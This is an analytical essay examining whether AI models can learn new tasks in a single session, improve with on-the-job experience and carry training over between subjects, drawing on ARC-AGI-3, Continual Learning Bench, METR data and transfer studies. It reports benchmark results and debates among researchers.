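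OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which the system kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised older material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of it, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that companies' results are less comparable when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if they report the settings and costs clearly.

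The Provider Adapter follows that principle, and it affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at its maximum reasoning setting. OpenAI's diagnosis also fits an odd result in the Standard harness, where the model scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. This is probably because, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

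ARC Prize still regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use its own settings, because those match how customers use its products. The Provider Adapter is the better guide to whether machines can learn a new task in one sitting. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and an employer would have no reason to switch off a model's memory. The Standard harness is more like a test for someone with amnesia who has to leave herself notes. Working from notes is useful when a task is too long to fit in a model's memory, but people don't need to do it for ten minutes of a puzzle game.

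Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher criticism that GPT-6 Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. That doesn't match the foundation's description of the adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old material but gives it no information about the games.

### How GPT-6 Astra learned the games

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they could solve the games. Instead it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Success depends mostly on whether the model works out the rules at all.

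The model's notes give some idea of how it does this. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When the foundation ran it in another harness that let it write and run code, it built small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle fights and predict where the patrols would go.

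Cotra suggested in 2023 that keeping written lessons like these could make up for poor in-context learning. By late 2026, systems that did this learned these games better than most people. So for tasks of this kind, the third premise of the argument for slow automation is false: machine learning systems do not need far more experience of a new task than people do.

The 99.9% run was still expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A company would pay 27 times as much to learn a task once if it could then use the result thousands of times, but not for a task that comes up once and takes a clerk ten minutes.

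### Were the games really unfamiliar?

Developers can raise a model's score on a test like this without making it better at learning. The model invents puzzles in the style of the test and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, little in the real test is new to the model.

The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. One piece of evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the static puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. The foundation's prompt didn't name the test or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. So it had certainly seen material from the test, though this doesn't prove that Google trained it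 on purpose-made puzzles.

The foundation took more care with ARC-AGI-3. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and it made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Half of the private games are for a competition. The other half are for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so some risk of leaks remains. Outside researchers generally can't get the private games, so *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent for exploring unknown environments, uses only the public ones.

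No such precaution can show what a company trained its model on. Developers have had three of the public games since a preview in July 2025 and the rest since March 2026, and they could have made any number of similar games. OpenAI was studying how its model played the public games a few weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out, although studying a model's failures is different from training it on the test.

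The competition shows how much systems can achieve when they are prepared for its format. The winner of the 2025 preview was a small neural network that learned during play which actions changed the picture and used this to guide its exploration. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, while most human players succeeded, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Faisal reports that the winning entry had reached 72.56% on the private games by December 2026. Entrants can build systems for this one kind of game, and such a system can evidently learn many unseen games without being much use for anything else, so a high score doesn't by itself establish a general ability to learn.

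Early harness experiments point the other way, because preparation on some games failed to carry over to another. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 after working with three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but the score on a second stayed at 0%. If narrow preparation were enough, the second score should have risen too. But the strategies were built by hand for a model with fixed weights, and training on thousands of games could have broader effects.

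Results from the cheaper models are a further reason for caution. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% and 2.82%. Success on ARC-AGI-1's static puzzles is weak evidence of how well these models cope when the format changes. GPT-6 Astra's success may likewise not carry over to a format that nobody could have prepared it for. The foundation plans another test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, and the first scores from models released before it will be more informative than further gains on ARC-AGI-3.

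OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as calling the result a step change in how efficiently a model learns. But the foundation doesn't regard the model as artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games are small, that the same action always has the same effect, and that each game has a fixed goal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the best models can quickly discover new rules within a format that was no longer new by September, but they don't support a claim as strong as Brockman's.

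### Has any system passed the 2023 test?

Someone in the 2023 dialogue asked, about a similar scenario, how far an AI system's training games would be from its test games if the distance from savannah to boardroom were 100. Nobody has an agreed way to calculate this distance, but the question helps in judging DeepMind's experiments with game-playing agents, which are closer to the original test than ARC-AGI-3 is.

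In January 2023, ten months before the dialogue, DeepMind presented AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on a vast range of small tasks in a simulated 3D world, where the objects and the rules for combining them kept changing. Given several attempts at each of a set of new tasks, AdA improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players, with no change to its weights. So a machine could already learn quickly in a single session when Cotra made her comparison. But AdA had needed billions of steps of training, and the new tasks came from the same simulated world, so on the dialogue's scale they were very close to the tasks it had trained on.

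SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, combines a Gemini language model with training on commercial 3D games. It plays from the picture on the screen using a virtual keyboard and mouse. In DeepMind's tests on games outside that training, including a Viking survival game and a research version of Minecraft, it completed more tasks than the previous SIMA. It could also improve at a new game through practice, with Gemini setting it tasks and judging its attempts. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 still had trouble with long tasks and remembered only a short stretch of play.

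Neither agent passes the 2023 test. AdA learned quickly, but only on tasks close to its training. SIMA 2 moved between real games, but following instructions in a new game is less than becoming decent at a new genre within an hour, and many of its training games, like the new ones, involved exploring a 3D world. GPT-6 Astra learns faster than the test requires, but on simple grids where nothing moves until the player does, so its results don't show whether it could learn a shooter.

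The test in its original form may also be impossible to run on a modern language model, because pretraining includes many guides to first-person shooters and the model has learned what an ammunition counter is before it plays. OpenAI cites a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. But the first *Slay the Spire* had been out for years, and players had written about it at length.

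Erdil should therefore have changed his mind somewhat. His doubts about in-context learning look much weaker than they did in 2023, but there is still little evidence for far transfer, the more demanding part of the test.

### Learning from a book

A game responds to every move, but a new employee often has to learn from documents such as manuals, contracts or regulations. The evidence on whether models can do this is less encouraging than the evidence from games, though it is also older.

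The best-known experiment used Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. One of the researchers learned from the same material for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a reference, the best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. The human scored 51.6 and 57.0.

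Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested the book's example sentences separately from its explanations of grammar. Almost all the benefit came from the examples, and the explanations did little or nothing to improve the translations, so the result was weaker evidence of learning a new task from a single book than it had seemed. The models seem to have matched words and phrases to sentences they had been shown, while a person who reads that the verb comes last can apply the rule to any sentence. If current models still learned this way, they would have trouble with a company's procedures, which usually contain many rules and few worked examples.

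In February 2026, researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench, a larger test with material closer to office work. (It is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, which tests improvement over a series of tasks.) CL-bench has 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents, which experts wrote or altered so that models could not know the answers from pretraining. The documents include the laws of an invented country, manuals for unfamiliar products and data from which the model has to infer a pattern. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every item on a detailed checklist. The ten models in the study solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models often ignored or misapplied information in the document, and they did worst when they had to infer a rule from data.

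These scores understate the quality of the answers, because the marking is all-or-nothing and a response that meets nineteen of twenty requirements counts as a failure. GPT-5.1 also dates from 2025, before the models that learned to play ARC-AGI-3, so its 23.7% is a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would score. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't replace a new measurement, though, because a game reveals a misunderstood rule on the next move, while a clerk who misreads a contract may not find out until a customer complains.

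## Do AI systems get better at a job with experience?

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of a small game in minutes. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 end soon after a player understands them, and a job can last for years. By her second year, an accounts clerk knows which suppliers send the same invoice twice, which manager wants to hear about problems before they reach his inbox, and which of her own habits cause mistakes. Her employer would rather keep her than hire a newcomer with the same qualifications. To replace her, an AI system would need continual learning as well as quick learning in a single session.

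### Patel's argument

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to turn his podcast's automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. These tasks are short and self-contained, with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model. But he rated the models five out of ten, and still hired a person to rewrite the transcripts.

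Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they absorb context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. His editors became very good by noticing many small things about his audience and his taste. A model may start out better than the average person, but it doesn't improve with practice. He can reword its instructions, but in his experience this produces far less improvement than he sees in employees.

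Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. When she fails, the teacher improves the notes for the student after her. Patel says that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, but that users have no other way to teach a language model.

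The comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words. A saxophonist's skill is largely in her breath, lips and fingers, whereas the rule that large invoices need two signatures fits in a sentence. An editor's sense of what will hold an audience is somewhere in between. Pretraining has also given a language model some ability at most office tasks, so giving it notes is more like giving them to a trained musician with an unfamiliar piece than to a beginner.

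Patel acknowledges that models improve within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs, it has picked up enough of his style to make good suggestions, but it loses all of this when the session ends. Longer sessions only partly help. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarises a long session to make room for more, and Patel found that it often undid improvements he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

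He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many parts of a job but could not build up the context needed to do all of it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He expected this to have enormous effects, because copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs, which human employees can't do.

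### Is it a matter of effort?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that Patel's difficulties had more to do with technique than with a basic limit. If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model his style, Patel could save a set of them to load at the start of every session. Programmers already protect hard-won improvements by writing comments beside the code that explain why it is there. Mowshowitz also thought people underestimate how much it costs to train a person. Many employees cost their employer more than they bring in for years, and few companies have put comparable effort into a single AI system, partly because a better model may soon replace it. He would have bet on an earlier date than 2032, although he expected AI systems to solve the problem with their own tools instead of learning exactly as people do.

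Mowshowitz's remedies would probably have helped with the podcast. But someone has to notice which examples are worth saving and which reasons are worth writing down, and a human employee does most of that herself. Mowshowitz said he could work out the details if he had a team and concentrated on it. A large company could afford such a team for a task that thousands of its staff perform, but a podcaster with two editors could not. On this account, the lack of continual learning hinders AI, most of all where each job is different.

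Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is nothing like human learning. He suspects that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that a model could do the same using comments from colleagues and its own judgement of the result. Models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably, and they learn less from each attempt, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thought something other than a lack of learning on the job usually held AI back in mid-2025. AI systems did worse than programmers who had three hours for a task, and experience in a particular job can't explain much of a gap that appears within three hours.

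### What experience is worth

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has a little data on how much experience helps people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers compared how maintainers and outside contractors handled recent issues from one of METR's own software projects. The maintainers also graded the contractors' work, from 0 for a fix that needed a fundamental redesign to 1 for one that was ready to use. Completion times are available for both groups on four issues.

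| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused by a missing file | 5 | 81 | 16 | 1 |
| Change to a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 6 | 0.25 |
| One part of a two-part issue | 5 | 69 | 14 | 1 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 19 | 0.75 |

The extra time varies much less than the ratios. The contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers on every issue, whether the maintainer took five minutes or twenty. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning unfamiliar software than general slowness. If so, the ratio would fall for longer tasks and in a contractor's second week. Four issues from one project are too few to establish this, and the contractor who had the hardest issue did it badly. Some contractors also lacked general knowledge and had to look up a tool or a statistical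 method.

A person does most of this learning once, whereas a model that starts each session afresh has to repeat it every time. This may take a model little time, since it can read a file in seconds, but reading the files was not enough for the three models METR tried, all from 2024. They had the knowledge of tools that the contractors lacked, but they had trouble with the wider context of the project. All of their attempts to add the simple comments failed, about thirty in total, although a maintainer had done the task in less than five minutes.

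The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. This affects how to read METR's time horizons, which are widely used estimates of how long a task AI can complete, because they compare AI with a capable newcomer. On these figures, a task that takes a newcomer ninety minutes, and that a model can do, may take an experienced colleague only five minutes.

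### Four ways to keep experience

The simplest way for an AI system to keep its experience is to keep the full history of its work in the model's input. This avoids losing details in a summary, and the model can use in-context learning, its best-tested way of learning quickly. But the input has a maximum length. Suppose a clerk reads and writes a total of 10,000 words a day, or about 13,000 tokens. An input of a million tokens, which several leading models allow, would be full after about 75 working days. The amount of computation also grows with the history, and a model may confuse old material with new well before the input is full.

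Writing notes and retrieving them later saves space. The system might record in a file that a supplier's prices exclude tax, then search the file when that supplier's next invoice arrives. It can do this for years, and a thousand copies of the model can share the same file. However, the system has to recognise that something is worth recording before it knows what it will need, and later it has to find the note and see that it applies. Patel's improvement was lost at the first step, because the summary included what the code did but not why.

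A developer can instead update the weights by training the model on its own experience. The lessons then take up no room in the input, and they can include habits that are hard to put into words. The main weakness is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills because the same weights contribute to many skills. If a company trains its model only on German invoices for a month, the model gets better at those, but nothing in the process stops it getting worse at French ones. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, which adds cost, or change only a small part of the network, which limits how much the model can learn. A company that wants a model trained on its own confidential work also needs its own version of the weights, and has to check each new version for mistakes.

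Some researchers are trying to build the updating into the model's design. In one approach, called test-time training, part of the network is a small learner whose weights change as the model reads. The model can then absorb a long document or a day's work without storing every word. But a memory of fixed size has to discard or blur some details, and a system that changes in use may learn errors as well as useful lessons. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested such methods on how well they predict text, absorb facts or learn a task from a prepared training set. Success on these tests is weaker evidence of learning on the job than improvement over a series of related tasks, which is what an employer would want to see.

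### Lessons in the input and lessons in the weights

These methods also differ in how a model can use what it learns. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. They used the same information for both methods, and invented it so that the model could not know it from pretraining.

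One of their tests used invented celebrities. The training text might say that Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, always giving her name before the description. The test then gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when it had all the training text in its input, but after fine-tuning on that text it was almost always wrong and did worse than guessing. It had also trained on a second group of celebrities, some of whose names came after their descriptions, and it kept choosing those names because it had seen them in that position.

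In another test, the researchers used nonsense words to describe a system of animals and objects across 2,200 short documents. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin. Fine-tuned models answered some reversed questions correctly this time, probably because other facts in the documents supported the same answer. Neither method did well on categories that the documents gave only one fact about.

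If a company fine-tunes a model on records stating that Acme Supplies belongs to Birch Holdings, the model may still be unable to identify which supplier Birch Holdings owns. Any clerk who remembered what the records said could work this out.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had the model read the training documents in its input and write out what followed from them, including reversed statements and links between documents, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. In many of the tests, fine-tuning then worked better than in-context learning. The conclusions added no information that wasn't already in the documents, so the improvement came from extra computation. An AI system might use the same method to learn from a day's work, by reasoning over a record of it and training on the conclusions overnight.

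The experiments mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and most of them tested knowledge of facts. A preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure gave similar results, but a procedure with clear rules is very different from an editor's taste. The study also didn't test whether the model could repeat this every night without losing earlier knowledge.

### Continual Learning Bench

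The most direct test of whether AI systems improve with experience is Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI published in June 2026. It has six series of tasks in different domains. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through it. Domain experts checked that the tasks were realistic and that lessons from early ones would help with later ones.

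In the database series, for example, the system answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the columns obscure names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. A system that remembers the names and conventions needs fewer queries on later questions. After question 20, the designers add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place, so a system that relies on what it learned earlier will give outdated answers.

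A good score could come from a strong model that learned nothing along the way. To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system twice. In the stateful run, it could use its experience of earlier tasks, and in the stateless run, it met every task as if it were the first. They then calculated the normalised gain:

gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

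Suppose a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1. Experience raised its score by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its gain is 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history did best, with an average gain of 25.4%. The average hides large differences, which can be worked out from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each series:

| Series | What a system could learn | Tasks | Gain of the best system overall |
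|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales forecasts | Growth rates shared by groups of products and shops | 12 | 71% |
| Database questions | Names and conventions in the tables | 40 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 90 | 24% |
| Software repairs | Where the important code is and how to test it | 19 | 23% |
| Survival estimates for an invented disease | Causes that hold across several biased studies | 20 | 7% |
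| Poker | The fixed strategy of each opponent | 120 | 3% |

Nearly half of the total gain came from sales forecasting. Each task in that series supplied another year of sales figures, and the system could keep its files, so having more data to forecast from may explain much of the gain. The average gain for the other five series was only about 16%. The poker result was particularly disappointing because one opponent called every bet and never bluffed, which a competent human player would probably notice within twenty hands.

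### Why memory sometimes made things worse

The researchers also compared several ways of retaining experience. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex kept one long conversation and summarised it as it grew. Mem0 automatically extracted memories and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step. In another setup, the model kept its own notes in a notepad. A system called ACE updated a playbook of lessons after every task.

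| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| ACE | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. ACE clearly did worse than the full history, and it also cost the most, about $63 for a run through all six series, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its full history. The conclusion is less clear for Mem0, which had a lower overall score but practically the same gain as the full history with the same model. The margins of error are also wide, about nine percentage points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

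The comparison also favours full history because the series were short. The longest had 120 tasks, and most had far fewer, so a system could keep all or most of its experience in the input. After a year in a real job, a system would have too much experience to fit and would have to use notes or weight updates, even if they worked less well. The benchmark didn't test any method that updates weights.

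Memory sometimes made performance worse. In poker, five of the twelve combinations of model and method did worse on average with experience than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker winnings) when it played each of the 120 hands without any memory, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The same notepad gave the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting.

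Some failures came from giving too much weight to the latest result. In the sales series, one system decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year until 2039. A year later, it decided it had underestimated demand and raised its 2039 forecast to 499. A human forecaster who remembered several years of sales would probably have changed her forecast much less.

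Other systems had stored the right lesson but didn't use it. In the disease series, systems have to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but each study measures only some of the traits that define the groups, so they have to fill the gaps from earlier studies. In the fifteenth task, one system had notes on the missing traits but treated 28 of the groups as if they belonged to another study, gave them all the same estimate, and scored almost nothing. Better storage would not have prevented this, because the system didn't recognise that its notes were relevant.

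The 25.4% figure still makes the systems look worse than they were, because no learner could reach a gain of 100%. In the database series, a full score requires a correct answer without a single query, but even someone who knows every table has to run a query to count the verified purchases. In the radio series, a full score requires naming every channel from the first scan, but some channels don't transmit until after the thirtieth. Nobody has calculated the highest gain that is possible.

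The experts judged whether the tasks were realistic and learnable, but the paper also gives no human scores. The tests show that the systems of early 2026 learned something from experience, though unreliably. Without human scores, they can't show how far those systems were behind an employee.

### What laboratories have released since

Six months after his first essay, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers have been improving since. He predicted that labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He didn't expect the first company that succeeded to dominate the market, because others would soon work out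 how the feature worked and copy it. He also saw labs' spending on training models skill by skill as a sign that they expected no quick solution.

Several products have gained better memories since his first essay. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic let Claude draw on a user's earlier conversations and introduced "skills", which are folders of instructions that the model opens when a task requires them. OpenAI's compaction, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, is another example. All these features rely on in-context learning. They make Mowshowitz's remedies easier to use, because users no longer have to build the storage themselves, but they can fail in the same ways as the notepads and summaries in Continual Learning Bench.

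The newest model in Continual Learning Bench is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, so the results predate the rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 and don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or anything later. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed twelve systems at the start of July. The newer models may well do better, since a model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game should be able to work out that a poker opponent never folds. But they might still overreact to last year's sales or ignore their own notes.

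Epoch AI has studied a similar question by having models play a card game repeatedly and measuring how much they gain from earlier attempts. As of September 2026, it analyses those experiments internally and no longer publishes the results as interactive charts.

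## How far does training on some tasks carry over to others?

Slow learning would matter less if AI systems did not have to learn every task separately. Ajeya Cotra raised this possibility when she asked about transfer from games and code. Suppose the economy contains 6,000 kinds of office task and a developer can afford to build training for 300 of them. If that training also makes a model good at most of the others, few tasks are left to train. If it improves only the 300, the other 5,700 remain, and new ones keep appearing.

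### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this kind of transfer is weak. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve short, well-defined problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem she can find, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks a language model is like the first student but more extreme, because developers train it on every contest problem ever set and on more that they generate.

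Sutskever's evidence is mostly everyday experience. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model brings back the old one. Models also do well on hard tests but have had much less economic effect than one would expect from their scores. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people for driving by giving them good vision and movement. But it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, so he suspects that people have a better method of learning than models.

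None of this measures transfer. Sutskever says the second student has the "it" factor, so she may do better later because she is more talented, not because she practised less. He also suggests that models may do better on tests than at work because developers look to the tests when deciding what to train on. Developers could correct that by training on a wider range of tasks, without changing how models learn. Showing that models transfer worse than people also requires measuring people, and psychologists have often found that practising memory exercises, for example, does little for a person's other abilities.

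### How researchers measure transfer

In the basic experiment, researchers take two identical copies of a pretrained model, train one on mathematics, for example, and test both on programming. If the copy trained on mathematics solves 46% of the programming problems and the other solves 40%, the transfer is six percentage points. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't tell how much of the 46% came from pretraining. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one subject makes the model worse at another.

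How far training carries over depends on how different the two tasks are. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) contrast a model that learns to shop on Amazon and then shops on eBay with one that learns to shop and then solves mathematical problems. They point out that much of the evidence for broad generalisation comes from cases like the first.

Scores can also rise because a model has learned how to present its answers. A model that has had only pretraining may be capable of answering a question correctly but ramble, or fail to put the answer where the marking program can find it. Almost any further training corrects this, which raises the model's scores in every subject without teaching it anything about those subjects.

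### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is a natural place to start because a computer can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on mathematical problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer, and another to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

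| Test | Before training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
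| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented claims | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two copies ended up about equally good at competition mathematics, but the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every other test, while the copy trained by imitation got worse on most of them. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model much more. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it stays fairly close to what it would have written anyway. Imitation trains it to reproduce another model's text word by word, which moves it further from its own way of writing.

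To summarise the results, Huan and colleagues calculate a transferability index. They take the relative gain on each test, average these gains within each group of tests, and compare the groups:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The reported index for reinforcement learning on the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics is 79.6. It comes mainly from the planning test, where the score rose to six times its starting level, so it is weak evidence that most of the benefit carried over. Without that test, the index would be about 15. The planning gain is also hard to interpret, because the copy that learned by imitation gained even more there while getting worse at programming and medicine. Both copies may mostly have learned to give their answers in the right form. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised scores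 by 15 points in science, 11 in programming and 3 in medicine, which is real transfer but far less than the 43-point gain in competition mathematics.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *ROSS* (2026) describes a method for retraining a model on its own earlier attempts. Retraining Qwen3.6 on mathematics raised its scores on all the programming and instruction-following tests. Retraining it on programming had mixed effects on mathematics, from a loss of 1.8 points on one test to a gain of 2.7 on another.

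### Why some subjects gain more than others

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of problems in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, where a model has to work out what a piece of code does without running it. For each subject, they trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 examples, then tested every copy on all six subjects.

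Models got better at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining covers the first three subjects heavily and the others much less. If they are right, training on logic puzzles helps a model use the mathematics it already knows rather than teaching it more. In earlier experiments, rewarding answers at random raised the mathematics scores of similar models, which supports this explanation because a model can't learn mathematics from random rewards.

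If that is right, even large gains on familiar subjects are weak evidence of an ability to learn new tasks. Logic puzzles are a closer comparison, and transfer was weak there. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result. A model trained on puzzles solved about 30% of them, while training on mathematics, science or logic brought little or no improvement on puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much of each subject the pretraining data contained, though, so logic puzzles might benefit little from training on other subjects because they are difficult, not because they are unfamiliar. Even within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects improved results on easy tests much more than on hard ones. If difficulty is the obstacle, such training might still help with a new but simple office procedure, whereas it might not if the obstacle is unfamiliarity.

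### From one workplace to another

Jobs involve a series of actions, such as searching, opening files and correcting mistakes, so experiments with AI agents resemble employment more closely than tests of single answers do. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a small Qwen model in each of five simulated settings and tested every copy in all five. The table shows each copy's success rates in per cent, with its training setting in bold.

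| Training | Online shop | Search questions | Crafting game | Household tasks | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Online shop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search questions | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting game | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household tasks | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

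Training in one setting raised success there by about 41 points on average, and by 3.4 points in the other settings. Much of the 3.4-point gain came from the grid world, the easiest setting for the untrained model. In the other four settings, training elsewhere added less than two points on average.

Within a single setting, the models generalised well. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised success on hard ones from 17% to 78%. Across settings, the clearest gain was on shopping tasks after training on search questions. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search box, while the trained one picked out the important words.

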